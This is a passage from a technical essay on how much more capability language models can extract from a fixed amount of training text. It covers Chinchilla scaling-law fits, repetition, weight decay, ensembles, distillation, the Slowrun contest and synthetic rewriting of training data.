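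Chinchilla shows that a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability. It was trained with the same compute as an older model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured its loss on a collection of web pages as 0.024 bits per byte lower than Gopher's, or roughly 0.07 nats per token. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. The new split between parameters and text doesn't account for the whole gain, because they had also switched to a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

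One reason is that the loss is an average over tokens of very different difficulty, so it can barely change while many individual predictions change a lot. Xu and colleagues compared two models of 1.4 billion parameters, one of which had also trained on passages with some tokens hidden. That model's average loss was only 0.03 nats lower, but its loss was at least one nat lower on 6.6 percent of tokens and at least one nat higher on 5.4 percent. It is harder to tell from this experiment whether the changes matter for tasks, because the largest improvement, ten points, was on a set of yes-or-no questions where the comparison model had scored below chance.

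A model can learn more useful things from data that gives a higher loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on chess games written in two orders. One order put the moves before the final position. The other put the final position first, so the model had to work out how the players might have reached it. The second order gave a higher loss, but after some further training on new tasks, the models that had learned from it solved chess puzzles equally well and judged which side was winning much more accurately.

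### How far the fits can be trusted

Thirty trillion tokens is about 60 times as many as the longest runs behind the Chinchilla fit used. The estimate of what remains at that point depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is larger than the whole data term at 30 trillion tokens. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also refits the original runs and puts E at 1.905, higher than either earlier estimate, which leaves a data term of only 0.009 nats.

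The infinite-model limit also extrapolates toward very few tokens per parameter, where the formula is known to fit badly. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula couldn't account for them. These runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, fewer than 0.4, and some had losses up to 70 percent higher than others trained with similar compute. No one has explained why their losses were so high. If very large models trained on little text really do perform that badly, the true saving is smaller than sevenfold.

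More recent work suggests that adding separate terms for model size and data is a mistake, because the sum implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Xu and colleagues tested this by training five sizes of model on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, repeating the text as often as was useful. Larger models benefited more from extra text. The researchers held back the losses at 400 million tokens from the fit, and a formula that lets size and data interact predicted them about five times more accurately than the additive formula did.

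Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the same pattern in models that read the text once. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, the new formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. On two large sets of runs they found k between 0.31 and 0.45, and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports about 0.41 for a third. On their own runs, the new formula cut the error for the largest held-out models from 5.2 percent of the loss to 0.7 percent. An error of 5 percent on a loss near 2 is 0.1 nats, several times the amount the corrected Chinchilla fit leaves at 30 trillion tokens. But on the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1 and the new formula did no better than the Chinchilla formula.

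The power k drops out of the calculation for an infinitely large model, so the expression (1 + β/α)^(1/β) still applies with the new exponents. The table gives the results for all these fits. Farseer is a public collection of about 400 runs, and SK-Grid is the set of runs that Videau and colleagues did themselves.

| Runs and formula | Saving in text | Gain in effective compute | Data-related loss left at 30 trillion tokens |
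|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants | 8.5 times | 51 times | 0.06 nats |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 7.1 times | 56 times | 0.025 nats |
| Chinchilla, 2026 refit | 6.2 times | 67 times | 0.009 nats |
| Farseer, sum of terms | 14 times | 150 times | 0.06 nats |
| Farseer, with interaction | 7.7 times | 93 times | 0.25 nats |
| SK-Grid, sum of terms | 8.1 times | 54 times | 0.05 nats |
| SK-Grid, with interaction | 2.7 times | 6 times | 0.3 nats |

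Patel says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and the table supports this for data efficiency, since no fit gives close to a hundredfold saving in text. The gain in effective compute is less certain, ranging from 6-fold to 150-fold. One fit puts it above a hundredfold, but the more accurate formula puts it below that for the same runs.

The remaining loss is the least certain number of all. Allowing for interaction raises it from about 0.05 to about 0.3 nats on the same SK-Grid runs. Videau and colleagues explain that they can't distinguish a floor from a slowly declining term because none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off. Their fitted E on Farseer is almost zero, but they warn against concluding that text has no irreducible loss. These fits therefore give little support to the claim that models have nearly exhausted what they can learn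 from their text, or to the opposite claim.

### What a different training method could change

The data term measures what one particular training procedure fails to learn. In their appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues attribute it to taking a limited number of training steps in a single pass over the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise stresses that the formula assumes the model sees each token once. This assumption holds even for an infinitely large model, so the bound does not cover repeating the data, changing the training objective or updating the parameters in a better way.

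Repeating text can also make a model worse. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, where a model memorises its training text at the expense of its predictions on new text. That term grows with model size, so past some point larger models trained on the same text perform worse. This makes the training method matter even more, because preventing overfitting changes the shape of the fitted curve. Kim and colleagues found that, at 200 million tokens, stronger safeguards against overfitting helped as much as having 2.3 times the text.

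A new method that halved B and changed nothing else would match the old method with 6.7 times less text at any given model size. If the model were also infinitely large, it would need nearly 50 times less. A higher β would help more, because the advantage would grow with the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues encouraged researchers to look for methods that raise both exponents.

Such methods may be hard to find. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites studies in which most changes to models and optimisers shifted only the offset E and did not change the exponent. That is evidence against a steadily widening advantage, but a shift in E can still matter. With the corrected constants, if a method lowered E by 0.025 nats, an infinitely large model trained on 30 trillion tokens would reach a loss that the old method could reach only with unlimited text.

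*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the Chinchilla formula to diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. The fitted irreducible loss, E, is higher for these models than for ordinary ones. The comparison is imperfect because the loss computed for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss. But the entropy of a text doesn't depend on which model is trained on it, so at least one of the fitted values of E must include a shortcoming of the method as well as the entropy of the text.

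Patel uses the bound to argue that scaling up current models can't close the gap with human learners, who must therefore be on a different curve. This is compatible with the claim that training could draw more capability from existing text, which requires a better curve than that of current models.

### What an ideal learner could extract

Solomonoff induction, an idealised learning method from the 1960s, provides a reference point that doesn't depend on any training recipe. It predicts by taking a weighted average over every computer program that could have produced the data so far, with a program's weight halving for each extra bit of length. Its excess loss, summed over all the data it will ever see, is at most 0.69 nats for each bit in the shortest program that generates data with the right probabilities.

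If a 10-gigabyte program could generate text with the same statistics as human writing, the ideal learner's total excess loss would be at most 55 billion nats, however much text it read. Over 30 trillion tokens, that averages less than 0.002 nats per token. The data term in the corrected Chinchilla fit averages about 0.04 nats per token over the same tokens, about 20 times as much. No one knows how long the shortest such program is, so the example shows only how little data an ideal learner might need.

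Solomonoff induction requires unlimited compute. Real learners have limited compute, and that limit alone may make them need far more data. Finzi and colleagues point to two proofs. In 2013 Berthet and Rigollet considered the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. They showed that, under common assumptions about which problems are hard, every reasonably fast method needs more data than the slow methods that use the data best. In 2018 Raz proved a more extreme result about memory. The learner sees strings of n random bits and is told whether the same hidden set of positions in each string contains an odd number of ones. With enough memory, it can identify the set from roughly n examples by solving equations, but if its memory grows more slowly than n squared, it needs exponentially many.

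So more compute or memory can replace enormous amounts of data in some problems. Neither proof is about human text, where the same increase in compute or memory could replace much less data.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, called epiplexity, of what a learner with limited compute can extract from data. For every program that can assign probabilities to a dataset within a time limit, they add the program's length to the length of the dataset when compressed with those probabilities. Epiplexity is the length of the program with the smallest total. It represents structure that the learner can discover and store, while the compressed data represents what still looks random to the learner. The output of a good encryption program, for example, has almost no epiplexity for a learner without the key, even though a short program produced it.

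They estimate epiplexity from a model's training curve, as the area between the curve and the final loss. For a dataset of D tokens that follows the Chinchilla formula, the estimate approaches a limit as compute grows:

β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1 − β)

With the corrected constants and 30 trillion tokens, this is about 420 billion nats, or 76 gigabytes, drawn from roughly 120 terabytes of text. The 2022 constants give about 130 gigabytes. Ten times as much text would supply about four times as much structure. These figures are probably too high for these models, since in the researchers' tests this method usually gave estimates several times higher than a stricter one. They also don't limit what other training methods could extract, because B and β come from the same fits as Patel's bound.

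One of their experiments shows why a curve fitted to small training runs could miss structure in the data. They trained a model to predict the output of a simple rule applied to a row of 32 bits, with some of the input bits hidden. The compute needed to reach the best possible loss rose exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as it would if the model had to test every combination of their values. Human writing also leaves out much of what produced it, such as the evidence behind a conclusion or the failed attempts behind a proof. If some of that can be inferred only with a lot of compute, it would appear as irreducible loss in small training runs.

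## Experiments that spend more compute on a fixed set of text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model reads each token once, so researchers need experiments to measure what a developer gains by training on the same text again or in some other way. They usually restrict these experiments to between 100 million and a few billion tokens, use as much compute as they can, and look for the lowest loss on unseen text. At that scale, known methods do as well as more ordinary training does with two to thirteen times as much text. The multiple depends heavily on what counts as ordinary training, and the most effective methods need far more compute than training on the extra text would.

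### How far plain repetition goes

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that further epochs add less and less. They described the decline with a formula for the effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant fitted to the experiments. While R is small, each repeat adds almost as much to D′ as an equal amount of new text. As R grows, D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*).

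If R* is 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique text, sixteen are worth 10.5 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16 times. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted the same formula to their own runs on 520 million to 2.6 billion tokens and found an R* of 4.4 for ordinary models. With that value, four epochs are worth 3.2 times the unique text, and the maximum is 5.4 times.

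The formula also implies that extra epochs can never hurt, which is wrong. When Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, the loss on unseen text fell for a while and then rose. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, but excluded most of the overfitted runs from their fit.

*Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* uses a simplified model that can be solved mathematically, and traces the harm from repeating text to a correlation between epochs. On the first pass, every batch is new, and its accidental features push the parameters in more or less random directions. On later passes, the parameters already carry traces of those features, so the pushes reinforce one another and the model memorises the features. Methods that reduce this effect should allow more epochs, and the experiments below are largely attempts to find such methods.

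### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues looked for the lowest loss they could reach by training on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. The Chinchilla ratio implies a model of 10 million parameters for that much text, but they trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion. With standard settings, larger models hardly helped, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for every model. Ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

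The setting that mattered most was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step:

new value = (1 − η × λ) × old value − η × adjustment

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. A parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps reinforcing it. Patterns that recur throughout the text therefore persist, while a change that fits only one passage fades. Developers commonly set λ to 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, a change that nothing reinforces takes about 6,900 steps to shrink by half. The best λ for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, which shortens this to about 220 steps at the same learning rate.

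After Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay along with the other settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew. It closely followed this curve, with the number of parameters N in billions:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The exponent is about three times the one for model size in the Chinchilla formula, so doubling the model halves the gap between the loss and its limit of 3.43. The first increases in size therefore help a lot, but later ones add little. At 1.4 billion parameters that gap is only 0.035 by the fit, which is the most a larger model could gain. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 2.09 times as much text, and an infinitely large model would raise this to 2.29 times. The curve has three constants fitted to only four model sizes, though repeating the runs with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02.

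Reducing the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, can improve a single model further. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens and found that cutting the batch size from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. Smaller batches make each adjustment noisier, which seems to hinder memorisation. They also reduced the need for weight decay, whose best value was only 0.3 at the smaller batch size. The two methods have partly the same effect, so their gains don't simply add up.

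Min then cut the documents into new sequences before every epoch, so the model rarely trained on the same sequence twice. Min also used one table of parameters for both input and output tokens, and applied weight decay to it. These changes lowered the loss to 2.946 and made it useful to train for 32 epochs. With the same changes, a model a tenth of the size kept improving for 240 epochs.

### Averaging several models

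Kim and colleagues got a larger gain from ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. They trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, varying only the random starting values and the order of the text. As they added models, the ensemble's loss approached 3.34. With just three models, the loss was already below the 3.43 that the researchers had predicted for a single infinitely large model.

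Averaging models' predictions helps because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Suppose one model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 and another gives it 1/8. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.08, or 1.39 on average. The average of the two probabilities is 0.31, which has a loss of 1.16. An ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members when their predictions are identical, and falls further below that average the more they disagree.

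Models trained on the same text disagree partly because each one memorises different chance patterns in it. If each model's error has a part that all the models share and a random part of its own, averaging K models divides the variance of the random part by K. This fits the measured losses, whose gap to the limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K. A theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Kim and colleagues cite, gives another reason for the disagreement. Many predictions can rest on any of several clues, and a single model tends to learn one and neglect the rest, so separately trained models may each learn a different one.

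Kim and colleagues found that a large ensemble does better when each member overfits somewhat more than the best single model, which they achieved by training members for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. This lowered the limit on the loss for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. If both the number of models and their size grew indefinitely, the loss would fall to 3.17.

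| Training on 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best setting | 3.75 | Measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model, strong weight decay | 3.57 | Measured |
| Eight such models averaged | 3.32 | Measured |
| One model of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, retuned | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

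The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. This multiple is the least secure figure of the set because it relies on two extrapolations, from ensembles of up to five models to infinitely many, and from four model sizes to infinite size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Compute-optimal training uses compute in proportion to the square of the amount of text, so 3.75 times the text corresponds to about 14 times the effective compute, and 5.17 times the text to about 27 times. Their fits predict similar gains in data efficiency on larger datasets.

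These multiples are measured against a strong baseline, since the standard recipe already repeats its text and uses a model far larger than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. The saving would be greater compared with a compute-optimal model trained on the text once.

### Putting the gain into one small model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Distillation can avoid this by training a new model, the student, on the output of an existing model or ensemble, the teacher. Kim and colleagues had their ensemble of eight generate text without a prompt, and trained a student of 300 million parameters on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens.

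The student reached a loss of 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32 and well below the 3.57 of the best ordinary model of its size. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over that model. The teachers had trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so the student's gain didn't come from extra text.

More surprisingly, a single teacher of 300 million parameters produced a student of the same size that outperformed it, with a loss of about 3.43. On Allen-Zhu and Li's account, the student learns the teacher's clues from the generated text and, because it starts from different random values, some others from the original text. It then behaves somewhat like an ensemble of two, even though the teacher can't supply information that the original text lacks. Keeping the original text in the mixture was essential, since models trained only on other models' output can deteriorate.

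The models with lower losses also did better on simple tests of science knowledge and everyday physical reasoning. On average, the best ensemble scored 9 percent higher than the best model without strong weight decay, and the best student scored about 7 percent higher than an ordinary model of the same size.

### A larger saving in mathematics

Kim and colleagues report a much larger saving, 17.5-fold, from continuing to train a finished model. They trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 further on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages. They compared the result with the same model trained on the whole collection with an earlier study's settings.

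| Further training | Average score on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, several epochs | 35.8 |
| 4 billion tokens, eight such models averaged | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

Smaller batches alone closed nearly half of the gap in scores between training on 4 billion and 73 billion tokens at the original settings. But the 73-billion-token run kept the original, larger batches. It might well have scored higher with smaller ones, and the saving from repetition and averaging would then be less than 17.5-fold. A single model trained on 4 billion tokens also remained more than three points behind the 73-billion-token run. The abstract of the version that Kim and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference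 omits the 17.5-fold figure but keeps the 5.17 figure.

### NanoGPT Slowrun and the choice of baseline

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest in which entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The main contest has almost no limit on compute, and smaller ones allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a server with eight H100 chips.

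The company's first experiments confirmed the importance of Kim and colleagues' finding. A model of 2.7 billion parameters performed worse than one of 1.4 billion without enough regularisation (the general name for weight decay and other safeguards against overfitting), but better with a weight decay of 1.6.

In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of models trained on 100 million tokens had performed as well as a standard model normally would with a billion. The models had 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total. Each new model trained partly on the predictions of the previous one. Halfway through training, the models also began to run ten of their thirty layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters.

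In *q0* (June 2026), Mandal, Berman and colleagues raised the figure to 12.9. They trained a few models for a very long time, rather than training every member from scratch, and saved a copy of each model every two epochs. They raised the learning rate sharply again after saving each copy, which pushed the model away from its current solution and made the next copy different. After a warm-up period, each copy also served as the teacher for the next. They used a small set of unseen text to decide which copies to include in the average and how much weight to give each. Their best result, a loss of 2.987, came from selecting among 480 copies of five models, which were trained for 960 epochs in total.

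The multiples come from a reference curve for nanochat, an openly available training recipe. The curve records the best loss that three sizes of nanochat model reached with various amounts of text.

| Tokens | Reference loss |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.73 |
| 200 million | 3.88 |
| 400 million | 3.37 |
| 600 million | 3.20 |
| 1 billion | 3.05 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.97 |

This reference is weak at the 100 million tokens that the contest allows. Mandal and colleagues' own model, trained on those tokens for one epoch with no ensemble, had a loss of 3.80, which already counts as a 2.3-fold saving. The reference may be weak partly because one epoch is too short to train any model properly. At half a million tokens per batch, it allows fewer than 200 updates to the model.

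Four ordinary epochs brought the loss to 3.365, the same as the reference model's at 400 million tokens. A good model and the amount of repetition that Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended three years earlier are therefore enough to cut the data needed about fourfold. If four epochs would also quadruple the value of a larger dataset, the 12.9-fold saving falls to about 3.2-fold compared with ordinary four-epoch training. That is close to the 3.75-fold saving that Kim and colleagues measured against their own baseline, which also repeated its data.

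Some of the contest's progress would also help a model trained only on fresh text. The loss fell by 0.36 between the first single model and the tenfold result, and about a fifth of that came from changes to the network, such as a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies between its layers). Making the same changes to the reference model would reduce the multiple further.

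On three simple question-answering tests, Mandal and colleagues report an even larger average saving of 16 times. This result adds little support because the scores are too noisy to convert into a saving. Near that point on the curve, an extra 200 million tokens raise the reference model's average score by only 0.3 percentage points, while the standard errors on the individual tests are about one point.

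### What the saved text costs in compute

Mandal and colleagues also trained a conventional ensemble with a loss of 3.048, which matches the reference at a billion tokens. They published its settings, so its compute is easy to estimate. It consists of eight models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained for 32 epochs on 100 million tokens:

8 × 6 × 1.8 billion × 32 × 100 million ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

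In the second half of training, ten of the thirty layers run five times each, so a token passes through 70 layers instead of 30. This raises the compute for the whole run by about two thirds, to 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A compute-optimal run on a billion tokens would train a 50-million-parameter model with 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The ensemble therefore used about 1,500 times the compute of a compute-optimal run on ten times the text.

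That overstates the extra compute, however, because a 50-million-parameter model wouldn't reach the same loss. The reference models are larger than the compute-optimal size. If the reference model had between 200 million and 1 billion parameters, the corrected Chinchilla constants imply that a compute-optimal run would need roughly 2 to 3.2 billion tokens and 1.2 to 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match it. On that basis, training on a fixed text took roughly 150 to 400 times as much compute as reaching the same loss with plenty of fresh text.

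By the same estimate, the ensemble's effective compute is some 400 to 1,000 times that of a compute-optimal run on the original 100 million tokens, which would take only 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. At this small scale, the gain is within the claimed range of a hundredfold to a thousandfold. However, the ensemble used about 150,000 times as much compute as the compute-optimal run would, and much of the gain requires no new method. One model of 1.8 billion parameters trained for four ordinary epochs already has an estimated 120 to 250 times the effective compute of the compute-optimal run. These figures are rough because the Chinchilla constants come from different text and from runs on at least 5 billion tokens.

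The compute needed rises steeply as the loss falls. Q Labs lists the hardware and time behind each record, and puts one hour on an eight-chip server at 100 times the compute of a single nanochat epoch. The table uses the reference curve above to convert the losses to equivalent amounts of fresh text.

| Slowrun record, 2026 | Server hours | Compute relative to one nanochat epoch | Loss | Equivalent fresh text |
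|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute contest, April | 0.25 | 25 times | 3.332 | 4.4 times |
| One-hour contest, April | 1 | 100 times | 3.195 | 6.1 times |
| Two-hour contest, May | 2 | 200 times | 3.144 | 7.5 times |
| Unlimited contest, March | 88 | 8,800 times | 3.045 | 10 times |
| Unlimited contest, April | 272 | 27,000 times | 3.001 | 12 times |

Between the two-hour record and the last row, compute rises by a factor of about 140 and the equivalent text by a factor of 1.6. A developer could get most of the saving with fairly little compute but would need far more to get the rest.

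Better methods can achieve the same result with less compute. Mandal and colleagues matched the result of 256 epochs of their conventional ensemble with about 56 epochs of their new method, a 4.6-fold reduction. Each epoch of the new method takes more compute, because the extra layers run from the start and the previous copy of the model also has to process the text, so the reduction in compute is closer to 2.6-fold.

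Time is a constraint as well as compute, because the steps of a training run must happen one after another. Small batches make better use of repeated text but require more steps. Min extrapolated from small experiments to a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. The near-optimal run would take 214 epochs, or about 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step on 6,144 chips, it would take 22.6 years.

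The total compute would be about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a leading developer could afford the run, but it would take too long. Even with eight times as many chips to speed up each step, it would take about six years. Min calls the example illustrative, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest dataset 3 billion tokens. Ordinary ensembles have less of this problem because their members can train at the same time, which isn't possible when each member learns from the previous one.

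### Other training objectives

Several researchers have changed what the model learns to do instead of how long it trains. In 2025, two groups reported that diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, beat ordinary models when both train repeatedly on a small amount of text. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result with 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model had a loss of 3.88.

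With strong weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. Since the diffusion figure is an upper bound, this small difference doesn't show that the ordinary model is better. The two were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of diffusion's reported advantage came from comparing it with an ordinary model that had too little protection against overfitting.

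Hiding tokens seems to help by itself. A diffusion model trains on a passage with a different set of tokens hidden nearly every time, which makes the passage harder to memorise. Xu and colleagues use the same effect in masked-input regularisation, which also trains an ordinary model on a partly hidden copy of each passage. Added to strong weight decay, this technique lowered the loss by 0.006 for a model of 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one of 1.4 billion. On a dataset of mostly computer code, it lowered the loss by between 0.008 and 0.020.

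The gain on web text was equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much data. It came mostly from better predictions of ordinary words and punctuation in difficult contexts, such as after a rare name or in a passage that mixes scripts. This fits the researchers' explanation that hiding tokens stops the model from relying on incidental details of the preceding text.

### Other architectures

Sparse training changes which parameters the model uses. In the version Wu and colleagues tested, a fixed share of the parameters is zero at any time. Training regularly sets the smallest active parameters to zero and activates others at random. This spreads the updates over more parameters, so each one adapts less to the repeated text.

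With half the parameters at zero, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9, which raises the maximum value of repeated text from 5.4 to 7.9 times that of the unique text. At 16 epochs, the longest runs tested, the formula gives 7.1 times for sparse training and 5.3 for ordinary training, an advantage of about a third. Sparse models with the best share of zeros for a given compute budget also needed 8 to 10 times fewer training operations to match ordinary ones. That count excludes operations on zeros, which ordinary chips don't automatically skip.

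A transformer, the standard design for language models, normally passes each token through a stack of layers with different parameters. A recursive transformer instead passes each token through the same block many times. Adding rounds increases the computation per token but adds almost no parameters with which the model could memorise the text.

In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained a recursive model with 27.6 million parameters on 10 million words, or about 13 million tokens. With 16 rounds, it averaged 46.2 on three language tests, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary model. More than 16 rounds lowered the score slightly, possibly because the model became harder to train. With 100 million words, a recursive model with 404 million parameters averaged higher than an ordinary one with 1.22 billion, but used substantially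 more compute.

Repeating layers helped only slightly in Slowrun too. In the one-hour contest, the two entries that introduced it lowered the loss from 3.295 to 3.278, though one of them also changed the learning-rate schedule. On the reference curve, about 4 percent more text would give the same improvement.

Some of the tests that Gülbahar and colleagues used come from BabyLM, a contest inspired by how little language children hear compared with the amount used to train language models. Its main categories allow 10 million or 100 million words and ten epochs, with no limit on compute. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category was trained to fill in hidden words, which were chosen during training based on how well it already predicted them. Other strong entries combined this objective with ordinary next-token prediction. In a comparison on five tests at 10 million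 words, the recursive model did best on grammar, but the contest winner had the higher average.

The contest doesn't report its results as an equivalent amount of text, and a single multiple of the training text would hide large differences between skills. When Gülbahar and colleagues trained ordinary models of increasing size on the same text, grammar scores levelled off early, but scores on a test of what properties things have, such as which animals can fly, kept rising with model size over much of the range they tried. The researchers suggest that this test depends more on memorised knowledge, so the safeguards that help a model generalise from little text may not help equally with remembering the facts in it.

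## Experiments that rewrite text or generate training data from it

Developers can also use compute to turn existing text into new text, and then train on both. Rewriting can make the facts and connections already in the text easier to learn, though it adds no facts about the world. In the most careful experiment so far, it raised test scores about as much as having three to four times as much unique text would. Other methods have produced larger reported gains, but they use a writing model that learned from text outside the corpus, so their results are weaker evidence of how much more the corpus itself could yield.

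### Why rewriting can help

Finzi and colleagues argue that even a fixed transformation of a dataset can create useful information for a learner with limited compute. According to the data processing inequality, no processing of a dataset can increase the information it carries about the world, but the inequality doesn't account for the effort of extracting that information. The limit doesn't apply to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because the checker supplies new information.

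*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that train on "A is B" and fail to learn "B is A". A model may train many times on the statement that a certain woman founded a certain company and still fail to name her when asked who founded it, because training gave it practice in only one direction. Rewriting the statement to start with the company can give it practice in the other direction.

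Ordinary pre-training also treats documents as unrelated. A research paper and the program that implements it have much in common, but the model usually learns to predict each one without seeing the other. Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit of synthetic text to the transformer's poor inductive bias (the built-in tendencies that shape how it generalises). An architecture that connected the two documents by itself wouldn't need the extra text, so rewriting and better architectures may provide some of the same gains.

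### Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining

Yang and colleagues' method uses these connections with almost no outside help. They first search the corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects. They then take a model already trained on the corpus and train it further to write one document of a pair when given the other. Finally, they use this model to write new documents based on ones from the corpus, and train another model from scratch on a mixture of original and synthetic text.

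Their explanation assumes that the two documents in a pair, d₁ and d₂, express a shared concept c. The probability of the second document given the first is then a sum over all possible concepts:

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁)

To write d₂ well, the model has to infer the concept from d₁ and then write something new about it. The results go beyond paraphrase. For example, given a forum post that rated coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans, and an article comparing the city's coffee scene with New York's.

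The experiments compare three models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The first repeats a small corpus 20 times, the second trains on a mixture of that corpus and synthetic text, and the third trains on far more unique text. The third model performs better than the first, and the table shows how much of that gap the synthetic text closed. Accuracy is the average over six question-answering tests, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss on unseen web text.

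| Run | Unique tokens | Accuracy with repetition | With synthetic text | With far more unique text | Accuracy gain recovered | Perplexity gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 42% | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 | 49% | 17% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 58.3 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 58% | 29% |

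The 58 percent figure needs qualification. Yang and colleagues describe the third model as having 20 times more unique data, but that ratio is exact only for the smallest run. They had 482 billion unique tokens in total, slightly less than ten times 50 billion, so the third model in each trillion-token run read them about twice. They justified the repetition with a smaller test, in which 200 billion tokens read twice gave almost the same average accuracy as 400 billion read once.

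The figure also depends on small differences in accuracy (1.3 points out of 2.3), and individual scores are noisy. In the test of reading text twice, the averages differed by only 0.1 points, but the scores on one set of questions differed by five points. Perplexity is usually steadier, and by that measure the synthetic text recovered much less of the gain in the two larger runs.

If performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of unique text, the recovered accuracy is equivalent to having 3 to 4 times as much unique text. The recovered perplexity is equivalent to having about 5 times as much in the smallest run but only 1.5 to 2 times as much in the larger ones. These gains are in addition to those from repetition. Yang and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, so tuning the repetition baseline separately may have produced some of the same gains.

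The comparison holds compute equal only in the final training run. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so writing the 125 billion synthetic tokens for the 3-billion-parameter model added only about 4 percent to the compute for the trillion-token run. But the method needs a fully pre-trained model to start from, which could double the total. Yang and colleagues also used twice the compute to train a 6-billion-parameter model by repeating the 10-billion-token corpus without synthetic text. It scored higher than the smaller model trained with synthetic text on some tests and lower on others. They suggest developers could combine the two approaches.

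Yang and colleagues used a ready-made model with 0.6 billion parameters to find related documents. The model only measures how similar two texts are and doesn't generate text, so it can pass on little outside knowledge.

The synthetic text improved with scale. In the smallest run, about 15 percent of the synthetic documents contained factual errors. That fell to 6.5 percent in the 6-billion-parameter run, compared with 1.8 percent for real documents. The share of synthetic documents unrelated to their source fell from 26 to 6 percent. The larger model could also use 250 billion tokens of synthetic text instead of 125 billion. The method may therefore work better at the size of leading models, though three runs are too few to establish a trend.

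### Rewriting with a model from outside the corpus

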